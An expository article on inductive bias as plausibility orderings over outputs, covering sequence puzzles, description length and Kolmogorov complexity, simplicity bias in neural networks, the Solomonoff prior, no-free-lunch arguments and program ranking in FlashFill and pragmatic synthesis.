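# Plausibility orderings as inductive bias in generation: short programs, checkable proofs and reward-model rankings

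## Inductive bias and orderings of outputs

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one answer to another when the data allow both. The term comes from machine learning, where a program must generalize from a limited set of examples to new cases. Systems that generate text, code or proofs make a similar choice, because a request for a sorting function or a proof of a lemma usually has many acceptable answers. The preference can be expressed as a plausibility ordering, which ranks candidate outputs from most to least preferred before anyone knows which are correct. A candidate is any output that the system could give or has sampled, and its rank is its place in the ordering. An ordering might put short programs before long ones, or easily checked proofs before obscure ones. Developers often rank chat replies with a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI preferences to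 score each reply.

### Several rules for three numbers

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number is twice the one before, but 14 fits equally well. Entry *A014206* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) runs 2, 4, 8, 14, 22, 32. These are the largest numbers of regions into which one, two, three and more circles can cut the plane, and *A386480* gives the formula for n circles as n² − n + 2.

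Any number can come next. Adding k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to the circle formula leaves the first three terms unchanged, because the product is zero at n = 1, 2 and 3. The fourth term becomes 14 + 6k, where k can be any number. Even once the fourth term is known, the fifth can still be any number, by the same argument with an extra factor of (n − 4).

The puzzle can also be posed as a programming task, in which the program must return 2, 4 and 8 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Both 2^n and n\*n-n+2 do this. An output is valid if it meets the task's requirements. If those three input-output pairs are the only requirement, both programs are valid outputs, and there is no fact about which one is right.

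*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the different meanings of bias in AI, uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's account of inductive bias. Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. He called the set of generalisations consistent with the examples the version space. At least one of them gets every new case wrong, so fitting the data does not guarantee correct predictions. A learner with no bias could only repeat its examples, so the everyday sense of "bias" as a fault to remove is misleading here, though a particular bias can be bad.

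No inductive bias suits every situation. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the standard lesson of learning theory is that every learning method a computer can run has restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

A bias can exclude some hypotheses altogether, as when a learner considers only straight lines, or merely prefer some to others. *Technical Note*, a paper on bias and stability, separates the two and describes a strong preference as one that gives way only when the less favoured hypothesis is substantially more accurate. A plausibility ordering expresses a preference, because even the lowest items on the list stay available.

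The simplest way to use an ordering is the first-fit rule, which returns the first candidate in the ordering that agrees with the data. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 8, we want the fourth term, and the ordering ranks formulas by their number of characters. The formula n fails on the first term, and 2\*n fails on the third because it gives 6. Then 2^n fits, so the answer is 16. Now suppose the ordering starts with polynomials up to degree two, lower degrees first, with whole-number coefficients between −9 and 9, and puts all other formulas after them. No constant fits, and no straight line fits because the steps between the terms are 2 and then 4. The only quadratic that fits all three terms is n² − n + 2, so the answer is now 14, although the data and the rule are the same.

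First-fit needs clean data. If one of the numbers were a misprint, the rule would reject the true formula and choose a contorted one that reproduces the error. The usual remedy is to balance how well a hypothesis fits the data against its rank in the ordering. In structural risk minimisation, a standard method of statistical learning, the learner uses a weighted sequence of hypothesis classes and adds a penalty that depends on a class's weight and its capacity (roughly, how many points it can label in every possible way). *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that choosing the sequence automatically chooses a simplicity ordering. The method must have a bias, because the class of all hypotheses is not learnable even under the weaker guarantee it offers.

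### Orderings, priors and scores

A prior assigns each candidate a probability before the data arrive. Sorting candidates by probability, with some rule for breaking ties, gives an ordering that a search can work through, because at most ten candidates can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a thousand can have a probability of a thousandth or more, and so on. Every candidate with a positive probability therefore has a finite rank. A score, such as a reward model's, also gives an ordering, but scores need not sum to a fixed total, and doubling all of them doesn't change the order. Best-of-N, which samples N replies and returns the one with the highest score, uses only the order.

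Converting a prior to an ordering discards the sizes of the gaps between probabilities. A prior of 51% on doubling and 49% on circles gives the same ordering as a prior of 99% and 1%. First-fit returns 16 in both cases, although the difference would matter to someone betting on the answer.

*Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) describes a setting where we can measure how much the gaps matter. A learner predicts a sequence term by term from a numbered list of rules, one of which is true. Hutter's "learning by enumeration" applies first-fit at every step, predicting with the lowest-numbered rule that matches the terms so far. Each mistake eliminates at least the rule that made the prediction, and the true rule never errs, so if the true rule has rank m, the learner makes at most m − 1 mistakes. Some lists reach that limit. Suppose rule i is "i ones, then zeros for ever" and the thousandth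 rule is true. The learner then wrongly predicts a zero after each of the first 999 ones.

Now suppose all the surviving rules vote, with rule i having weight 1/(i + 1)². With only two possible symbols, every wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The thousandth rule has a weight of about one millionth and always survives, so the vote can be wrong at most 19 times.

This improvement comes from letting rules lower down the list influence the prediction. It doesn't depend on information in the gaps, because Hutter's weights are computed from the ranks alone. But the gaps determine how much influence the lower rules have. If rule i has the weight 1/3^i, each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined, so the highest surviving rule decides every prediction and the learner makes the same 999 mistakes as first-fit. If the prior keeps the same ordering but is flat enough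 to give the thousandth rule a weight of 1/2000, the limit falls to 10.

### Ranking outputs and ranking hypotheses

The examples so far have moved freely between ranking rules and ranking answers. These are different orderings, and they can disagree. Add a third rule to the puzzle: from the fourth term on, each number is the sum of the three before it. This gives 2, 4, 8, 14, 26. Suppose the prior, after seeing 2, 4, 8, leaves 40% on doubling and 30% each on circles and on sums of three. The most probable rule is doubling, which gives 16. The most probable next number is 14, with 60%, because two less probable rules agree on it. (They part at the fifth term, where circles give 22.)

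An ordering of hypotheses about the world is a guess about which is true, and later observations can show that the guess was wrong. An ordering of outputs can instead express a preference among several acceptable ones. If ten programs all meet the specification, putting the shortest first reflects what the user would like to receive, and no later observation refutes that ordering.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model with separate orderings for languages and strings. An adversary picks a target language, which is an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of languages. The generator must produce strings from this language, but which language was picked is unknown. Both orderings are fixed numberings, but only the numbering of the strings represents a preference. The paper's examples are preferences for short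 programs, human-checkable proofs and plausible dialogue.

### Description length

The most studied ordering is "shortest first". The description length of an object is the length of the shortest program or code for it in a stated language. *Where Induction Runs Out* (Ganeshan, 2026) uses a language for number sequences in which the lengths are easy to work out by hand. Each rule is a recurrence, an equation that ties each term to the ones before it. A whole number k takes 2⌊log₂(k + 1)⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and a number with a sign takes one more bit. The length of a rule includes the bits for the number of earlier terms it uses, the degree of its coefficients as polynomials in n (zero if they are constants), the coefficients themselves and the starting terms.

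Doubling uses one earlier term (3 bits) and constant coefficients (1 bit), which are 2 and −1 (4 bits each), and it starts from 2 (4 bits). That makes 16 bits. The same sum for other rules with constant coefficients gives these lengths:

| Rule that fits 2, 4, 8 | Next two terms | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Double the previous term | 16, 32 | 16 |
| Repeat the three numbers for ever | 2, 4 | 36 |
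| Add the previous three terms | 14, 26 | 40 |
| Count the regions cut by circles | 14, 22 | 44 |

Storing the three numbers directly takes 23 bits, and doubling is the only rule in the table that takes fewer. Repetition also ranks ahead of the circles in the table, an order few mathematicians would endorse. Shortness in this language is precisely defined, but it only partly matches what people find natural.

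Code lengths can be converted into a prior. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords in such a code is at most 1, so these values can serve as probabilities. The 28-bit difference between doubling and circles becomes a factor of 2^28, or about 268 million, which is a lot of confidence to base on three numbers and a choice of notation.

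Preferring the shortest rule is a good bias for famous sequences, but the confidence is much less deserved for OEIS sequences in general. Ganeshan ran a learner that always adopts the shortest recurrence fitting the terms so far, provided that it is shorter than storing the terms themselves and there are a couple of terms to spare (it would wait for a fifth term before accepting doubling). On 61 classical sequences, the learner had to replace a rule it had adopted in only 2. It did worse on 20,000 sequences from the OEIS. For 315 of the 2,780 that had a recurrence at thirty terms, it had earlier adopted a shorter, wrong one, because of what Ganeshan calls a deceptive prefix. Another 1,887 fitted a recurrence early on but none at thirty terms, and when Ganeshan reran these on every available term, only 29 had one.

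All these lengths depend on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that, for every object, the lengths of its shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most c. This is because one can write an interpreter for the second language in the first. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in the second language gives a program in the first that is longer by the length of the interpreter, whatever the object is. Researchers therefore often speak of the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts, without naming the language.

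For ranking, though, a constant can change the order. Suppose language A has a power operator. Doubling is then 2^n, which takes 3 characters, and the circle formula is n\*n-n+2, which takes 7. Suppose language B has multiplication and loops but no power operator, and the shortest way to add one is a 20-character definition at the start of the program. The circle formula still takes 7 characters, but doubling now takes 23. First-fit by length therefore returns 16 in language A and 14 in language B, even though the lengths have shifted by no more than the theorem allows. A shift of 20 characters would seldom matter between programs of a million characters, but many of the outputs people ask for are short.

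Hutter regards Kolmogorov complexity, K, as an excellent universal measure of simplicity and builds a prior on it, giving each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K). Sterkenburg is more sceptical, because K depends on the choice of programming language. For any two fixed languages, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows. But for any fixed sequence, the languages can be chosen to make the difference between the two complexities arbitrarily large, since a language can have a one-letter command for that sequence. Sterkenburg adds that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function, so any bias can be described as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. This seems right for ranking particular outputs, where "simplest first" determines little until a language is specified. No program computes K, so a working system needs a cruder measure anyway. A preference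 for simplicity can also arise without anyone choosing a measure, as in neural networks, which tend to favour simple functions.

### Lu's theorem on orders of evidence

First-fit needs a list of hypotheses to try in order. In *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, Lu (2026) asks more generally when a learner of any kind can make only finitely many mistakes. The answer also involves an ordering, but of evidence rather than hypotheses.

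The setting is binary prediction. The target is a fixed function that labels every input 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class. Inputs arrive one at a time in any order, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the true one. Lu calls the class consistent if some learner makes only finitely many mistakes for every target and every sequence of inputs. The number of mistakes need not have a common limit across targets and sequences.

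A trace is the set of labelled inputs seen so far, with order and repetitions dropped. Now put all the traces that targets in the class could produce into one linear order. Among the subsets of a trace, the trace itself included, one comes earliest in that order, and Lu calls it the selected evidence. The theorem is that a class is consistent exactly when there is a linear order on traces that meets two conditions:

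- Conflict separation: if two traces give some input opposite labels, they select different evidence.
- Well-foundedness for each target: among the traces that agree with any one target, no sequence goes down the order for ever.

An order like this yields a learner. When the selected evidence is r, the learner pools the labels from every possible trace that selects r. By conflict separation, these labels never contradict each other, so the learner predicts the pooled label where there is one and 0 elsewhere.

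If a prediction is wrong, the learner adds the true label to its trace. The larger trace has all the old subsets and some new ones, so its earliest subset is either r or an earlier one. If it were r, the larger trace would be in the pool, so the pool would already have contained the true label and the prediction would have been right. Each mistake therefore moves the selected evidence strictly earlier in the order, which by the second condition can happen only finitely often. For the converse, Lu starts from a successful learner, feeds it only the examples in a trace that it gets wrong, and builds the order from these transcripts of mistakes.

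One of Lu's examples is the class of functions that assign the label 1 to only finitely many whole numbers. If traces with more 1-labels come earlier in the ordering, and ties go to the trace with fewer entries, the selected evidence is the set of 1-labels seen so far. The learner predicts 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the target assigns 1 only to 3 and 7, the learner errs only when it first sees each of those numbers, but it might make a million mistakes on another target in the class.

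When the inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Lu proves that a class is consistent exactly when its functions can also be put in a numbered list. The proof that such a list is sufficient uses first-fit, where the learner predicts with the first function on the list that fits. Over larger domains, an order on evidence can be enough even when the functions cannot be listed. Lu's example uses the countable ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and the functions that give 1 below some threshold and 0 from there on. There are too many thresholds to list, but a learner can start with the threshold above everything and lower it after each mistake. The mistakes must end because a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever.

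The theorem ranks finite records of evidence, so it has no bearing on which of two valid programs to return. It is also not a practical algorithm. Lu describes it as a structural result, and over arbitrary domains the order's existence depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. The theorem doesn't justify a preference for simplicity either, because the order it guarantees need not put anything simple first.

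### Three meanings of "first"

"First" has three meanings in this field when it describes an output's place in an ordering, and an ordering that is good under one meaning can be poor under another.

Sometimes a user receives only the first output in the ordering, so if it is bad, the lower-ranked outputs don't help. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave language models puzzles with several correct solutions and found that each model kept returning the same one.

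A search program tests candidates one after another, passing each to a checker, such as a test suite or a proof assistant, that determines whether it is valid. A failed candidate uses some computing time but never reaches the user, so it can make sense to start with an unlikely candidate that is quick to test. The first candidate a search reaches can match the first one a model returns, but the two orderings are distinct. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, the usual answers often match the first solution that a certain orderly search would find, but Hou and Tang use the search to describe the outputs and do not claim that the models carry one out.

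Finally, outputs can be ordered by when a generator that never stops produces them. Ganju and colleagues give every string in the target language a deadline that depends on its rank. If the deadline is the square of the rank, the fifth string must appear by step 25. If it appears at step 26, it earns no credit, even though it is valid.

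## The preference of neural networks for simple functions

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine which function it computes. Training changes the weights until the outputs match the examples. Large networks can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so a great many functions agree with the training data, and each training run ends at one of them. The network's design supplies an ordering of these functions, even though nobody writes one down. Researchers can measure this ordering by setting the weights at random and recording which functions the network computes.

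### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a network small enough for counting. It takes seven binary digits as input and returns one, with two layers of 40 units in between. Its outputs for the 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, listed in numerical order of input, form a 128-bit string that identifies the function. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

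Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion sets of weights and found that some functions came up again and again. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no function twice. When the functions were ranked by frequency, their probability was inversely proportional to their rank. The function at rank r has a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the top function appears in about 1.1% of draws and the thousandth in about one draw in 89,000. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed this relationship. Sampling can only confirm the formula for functions common enough to appear, so it is an extrapolation for nearly all of the 2^128.

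To see which functions rank high, the researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a computable measure that comes from a method of file compression. The algorithm reads the string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. The complexity is the number of dictionary entries (averaged over reading forwards and backwards) times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A string of 128 zeros gets the minimum, 7, while random strings reach almost 180. All the frequent functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, also correlated with frequency, though the measures detect different regularities.

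Only simple functions seem to rank high in this ordering, but some simple functions are rare. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five inputs, where the output is 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. The function's output string is 1001 repeated eight times, which compresses well, yet it never appeared in 100 million random draws.

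### The Solomonoff prior

Random computer programs show a similar pattern. If a general-purpose computer reads its program, written in a prefix code, from a series of coin tosses, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). The probability that the computer outputs x is therefore the sum of 2^(−n) over all programs that output x. This is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the idea in the 1960s.

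If the shortest program for x has 20 bits, x has a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Longer programs for x add to this probability, but Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that they raise it by at most a constant factor, which depends on the computer but not on x. The probability of x is therefore 2^(−K(x)) up to that factor, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of its shortest program.

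In the experiments on networks, the random weights take the place of the random program, and the function takes the place of the output. Levin's proof does not carry over, because it relies on the fact that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, whereas a network's probabilities are computable. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a weaker bound from earlier work on maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

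Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function f. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability. The derivation requires the map from weights to functions to be simple and nonlinear, and many settings of the weights must give the same function. The map also must not produce mainly pseudorandom strings, which have short programs but look complex to a compression algorithm. The evidence that networks meet this last condition is experimental.

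The bound is only an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be rare, such as the one that compares two inputs. It shows only what form a network's bias must take if there is one. The random draws establish that the bias exists.

### Weakening the preference

Neural networks produce simple functions more often than complex ones, but some other property could be the reason they generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this by varying the strength of the preference for simple functions. Its networks have seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, each with an S-shaped (tanh) response, and their starting weights are drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When σ is large, a deep network of this kind becomes chaotic, so even similar inputs lead to unrelated outputs. Simple functions then lose part of their advantage.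 The 2023 preprint shows that the advantage disappears in the limit of infinite width, depth and σ, where every function is equally likely.

The researchers trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from a thousand random starting points for each target function. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training examples, and choosing one uniformly at random predicts the other outputs no better than coin tosses. On simple targets, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than the network with σ = 8. The σ = 1 network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network typically learned a more complex one. The advantage of the σ = 1 network shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

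The σ = 8 network is still strongly biased towards simple functions by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^(−39), so even a particular one of these simplest functions would come up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, which counteracts the preference for simple ones. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity have about the same total probability. The σ = 1 network comes close to this balance. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at one level of complexity are together about a thousand times as likely as those 100 bits simpler, even though each one individually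 is much less likely.

An ordering discards the sizes of the gaps between probabilities, which matter a great deal here. Both networks broadly rank simple functions above complex ones, and a first-fit learner that used either ranking would favour simple answers. Training instead ends at any particular function that fits with a chance roughly proportional to that function's prior probability. A huge number of low-ranked functions can therefore be more likely, in total, than the few at the top.

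For small networks, there is good evidence that training finds functions that fit the examples roughly in proportion to how often random sampling would give them. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared these two frequencies, using an approximation to random sampling, and found that they agreed closely for one choice of weight variance and much less well for another. Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the learned functions would be by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance of fitting the training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both values of σ.

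Mingard and colleagues also trained larger networks on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Increasing σ or the number of layers again led to more errors on new images. When they replaced a quarter or a half of the digit labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the difference between the networks narrowed. These results fit the same explanation but are weaker evidence, because the networks are too large for the full prediction and changing σ may affect more than the preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which arise during training.

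### Language models and an exact reference

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, but a version restricted to short programs can be computed. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) use one to test language models. Their machine, F, has five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, start a loop and end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. For some tasks they also gave more weight to faster programs.

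The result is exactly what the examples imply under this prior. Programs that contradict the examples get zero weight, and each possible output gets a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that produce it. If two programs remain, predict different outputs, and differ in length by one bit, the shorter program's output gets a probability of two thirds and the other gets one third. No predictor does better on average when the tasks come from this prior.

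Ozelim and Zenil gave language models two kinds of task. In one, the model is given up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs, then predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it continues an output string one symbol at a time. They scored how closely the model's probabilities matched the exact ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible predictor. A predictor that always gives equal probability to 0, 1 and "end" scores 0.5.

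Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5. Many of them still gave correct answers, and the best reached 92% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.33. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with the score across models, and larger models did not score higher. A model can be accurate and still score badly because accuracy depends only on which answer it ranks first, while the score depends on all its probabilities.

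The models' errors do not seem to come from favoring simplicity too strongly. Only 2.8% of wrong answers matched the output that the exact reference ranked most probable, while 41% copied an output from the examples. Models also lost correct answers as they saw more examples, about once for every two tasks they newly solved. The exact reference did so only once for every nine, and it had recovered every lost answer by the last example.

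A low score does not show that a language model has no preference for short programs. The prompt mentions a fixed program but does not describe F or its prior, so the score could come from a different prior, poor updating on the examples, or both. The choice of machine also matters more than usual because, as Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge, the constant in the invariance theorem is about as large here as their whole budget for program length. Even the predictor that scores 0.5 corresponds to a simplicity prior on a machine that can print symbols but has no loops. Ozelim and Zenil's more careful conclusion is that the models' probabilities resemble those of a machine without loops, or simple statistics of recent symbols, more than those of F. These results do not conflict with the random-weight experiments, which used untrained networks and a different kind of task.

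### The no-free-lunch argument

The Boolean experiments can also illustrate the best-known objection to any general preference for simplicity, a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of 64 of the 128 inputs and must predict the label of another. Of the 2^64 functions that fit the examples, exactly half give the new input a 0 and half give it a 1, so either prediction is right for half of them. The same holds for each unseen input and each training set, so every learner's average error on unseen inputs, over all 2^128 targets, is 50%. A learner that prefers simple functions therefore does no better on average than one that prefers complex functions or one that guesses.

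A learner that beats chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. Mingard and colleagues report a case in the 2023 preprint. The parity function returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is even. With five inputs and half of the 32 cases for training, a standard network predicted the remaining cases less accurately than random guessing would. (With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 cases, it learned parity well.)

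The usual answer is that real tasks are not a uniform sample of all possible functions. Most of the 2^128 functions are close to patternless, and nobody needs to predict them. A learner that ignores them can also lose very little accuracy on them. There are fewer than 2^99 programs of up to 98 bits, so fewer than two in a billion of the functions have a program that short. A learner could predict all of these perfectly and offset that by doing worse than chance on the others by less than one part in a billion on average.

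There is some direct evidence that real data have structure. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but the preprint cites an estimate that the dataset effectively varies in only about 15 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is about 35 dimensions out of 3,072. These estimates concern the images rather than the rule that labels them, so they support the claim only indirectly.

Past success with simple rules does not fully answer the objection. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. If every sequence of tasks is equally possible, the tasks solved so far carry no information about the next one. In their evolutionary example, a population of creatures starts with every possible behaviour in equal numbers, and each day those that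 respond wrongly to one input die. After three days, all the survivors respond correctly to the three inputs they have faced, but when they face a new input on the fourth day, they survive only at the rate of chance. For evolution to favour learners that generalise, some behaviours must have been more common than others in the initial population.

### Simplicity as an assumption

Valle Pérez and colleagues call the preference for simple functions the main reason that networks generalise. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that explanations of this type rely on the simplicity of the individual function that the network finds, which no theorem connects to generalisation. Classical learning theory does have theorems about the simplicity of a class of functions, which show that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class, its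 error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

The distinction matters because a small class can consist of complicated functions. The 2023 preprint gives the example of seven-input functions that return 1 on exactly 32 inputs. Only about one in 200 million seven-input functions meets this restriction, so knowing that it holds would help a learner. But the class includes both functions with the 32 ones in a single block and functions with the ones scattered at random.

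Valle Pérez and colleagues have a theorem that applies to individual networks. It bounds the expected error using the probability that a network with random weights would label every training example correctly. They tested it on a convolutional network with 10,000 training images divided into two classes. On MNIST the bound was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the measured error was 32.0%. Applying the theorem to trained networks requires assuming that training selects functions roughly in proportion to their probability under random weights.

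This theorem does not justify a preference for simplicity, because it holds for any prior fixed before the data arrive. A prior that favoured complex functions would have an equally good guarantee on data that matched it. The objection therefore seems right about justification, but it does not undermine the causal finding that weakening the preference for simplicity in small networks led to worse predictions on simple targets. The experiments explain why networks succeed on data that are simple in the relevant sense, but they do not show that data had to be simple in that sense.

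Which functions are simple in "the relevant sense" depends on the network as well as the data. A one-line program computes parity, but the five-input network did worse than chance on it. The function that compares two inputs is simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity and easy to program, but a network with random weights almost never computes it. A network's own ordering of functions therefore only partly matches an ordering by program length.

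Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions with the Solomonoff prior, has a guarantee that needs no such assumption, but the guarantee gives no special support to simplicity. Consider a learner that averages the predictions of every computable probability model, giving each a positive weight w. Suppose its loss at each step is −log2 of the probability it gave to what happened. Then on any sequence, however long, its total loss exceeds that of any given model by at most −log2 w. For a model with weight 2^(−50), the excess is at most 50 bits. This holds for any choice of positive weights, which determine only how large the excess over each model can be.

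The averaging learner is also uncomputable. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no algorithm can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff and Levin's framework tries to avoid this problem by widening the class of predictors, but Sterkenburg argues that a more general version of Putnam's argument applies to the wider class too.

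Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction while accepting that simplicity depends on the language. They propose measuring how accessible a piece of information is to a learner, given everything the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can retrieve it on a computer with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play. In their version of Solomonoff induction, programs can use everything the learner already has, and shorter programs still get more weight. They prove that another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the predictor's own code contains further information about the data, such as next year's sports results.

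This is a reason to choose a language that reflects what the learner already has, but it does not show that the world will be simple in that language. The guarantee compares Solomonoff induction with other predictors, and if the data have no pattern that any of them can exploit, they all do badly.

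## Choosing short programs that fit the examples

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers a text transformation from one or two examples. If a user types "Gates" next to a cell containing "Bill Gates", FlashFill finds a program that turns the full name into the surname and runs it on the rest of the column. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft published the method in 2011, and researchers call the general task programming by example. Many programs fit the examples, as with the sequence 2, 4, 8, and choosing the shortest one fails even for extracting surnames.

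### How FlashFill ranks programs

*Quantitative Programming by Examples* (Gulwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) describes a simplified version of the language in which FlashFill writes its programs. A program outputs one piece of text or joins several. Each piece is either a constant or a stretch copied from the input, which starts and ends at fixed positions or where the text matches a pattern. One program for our example outputs the constant "Gates", another copies characters 6 to 10, and a third copies everything after the last space. Given "Ada Lovelace", they return "Gates", "ovela" and "Lovelace". Only the third program is right, and it is the longest because a pattern takes more symbols to write. Choosing the shortest program that fits the example would select the constant and fill the whole column with "Gates".

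Many more programs than these three fit. We can cut "Gates" into one to five pieces and make each piece either a constant or a copy from fixed positions, which already gives 162 programs that fit.

A second example would rule out the constant, but FlashFill is meant to save typing. It therefore applies first-fit to a different ordering, which ranks programs by how likely the user is to have meant them. A designer can write such a ranking by hand, for example with a penalty for constants. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, instead trained a ranking function by supervised learning. The function only has to rank one correct program above all the incorrect ones, because the order of the correct programs doesn't affect the output. On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, the ranking cut the average number of examples needed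 from 4.17 to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

Penalizing constants would not be enough. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) compares two programs that fit the same example, but one turns "Yoshua Bengio" into "Y Bengio" and the other turns it into "s Bengio". A rule that copies the fourth letter from the end of the first name would produce the "s", although it would give the correct initial for "Yann".

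The preference for programs that work on many inputs can make FlashFill's code long. In one of Gulwani and colleagues' tasks, the user wants the second date in "06/08/2010 and 08/05/2010", written as "August 5, 2010". FlashFill's program searches for the word "and" and for a pattern that covers several date formats. A programmer who had seen the column would copy characters 16 to 25, because every row has the same layout. That shorter program is correct here, but FlashFill cannot determine this from a single row.

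Gulwani and colleagues get the shorter program by using two rankings in turn. FlashFill's normal ranking picks a program from the few examples, and running that program on the rest of the column produces many more. The search then starts again with a ranking by size or speed. The extra examples exclude programs that behave differently on the column, which makes this much safer than ranking by size from the start, when length is a poor guide to what the user meant. A final step rewrites parts of the result in ordinary Python. Averaged over 701 tasks, the method improved on plain FlashFill 1.26-fold in size and 1.53-fold in speed.

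The ordering can also depend on the example. *Textual Features for Programming by Example* (Menon, Tamuz and colleagues, 2018) uses a list of Oscar winners in which some names occur twice. The user wants each name once, followed by a count in brackets. The input has duplicate lines and the output has none, which suggests a function that removes duplicates. Brackets that occur only in the output suggest a function that adds them. The system learns from a set of training tasks how reliable each clue is, and uses this to give every building block a probability. A program's probability is the product of its blocks' probabilities, and the system tries programs from most to least probable until one fits.

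Each extra block multiplies a program's probability by at most 1, so the search tends to reach long programs late, but how much a block lowers the probability varies. In the paper's illustration, a step that removes duplicates has a probability of 0.2. Adding it divides the program's probability by five, as does splitting the text at opening brackets (0.1) rather than line breaks (0.5). With about 100 features and clues, the search solved the Oscar task in 0.5 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for brute force.

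### Users who pick informative examples

A user's choice of examples is evidence of which program they want. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, work with regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings. A user who gives "123-7890" as an example probably doesn't want the pattern that matches every string, even though that pattern is very short and fits the example.

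Pu and colleagues formalise this with the rational speech acts model, a theory of communication in which a speaker chooses informative words and a listener takes that choice into account. They illustrate it with four patterns and four strings. A literal listener who hears a string divides belief equally among the patterns that match it. The string 01 matches two of the patterns, so each gets 1/2. For 0 the share is also 1/2, for 001 it is 1/3, and for 00, which only one pattern matches, it is 1. Adding up the shares for each pattern gives a score:

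| Pattern | Strings it matches | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Two 0s, then one or more 1s | 001 | 1/3 |
| A single 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One or more 0s, then a single 1 | 01, 001 | 5/6 |
| One or more 0s, then any number of 1s | 0, 00, 01, 001 | 7/3 |

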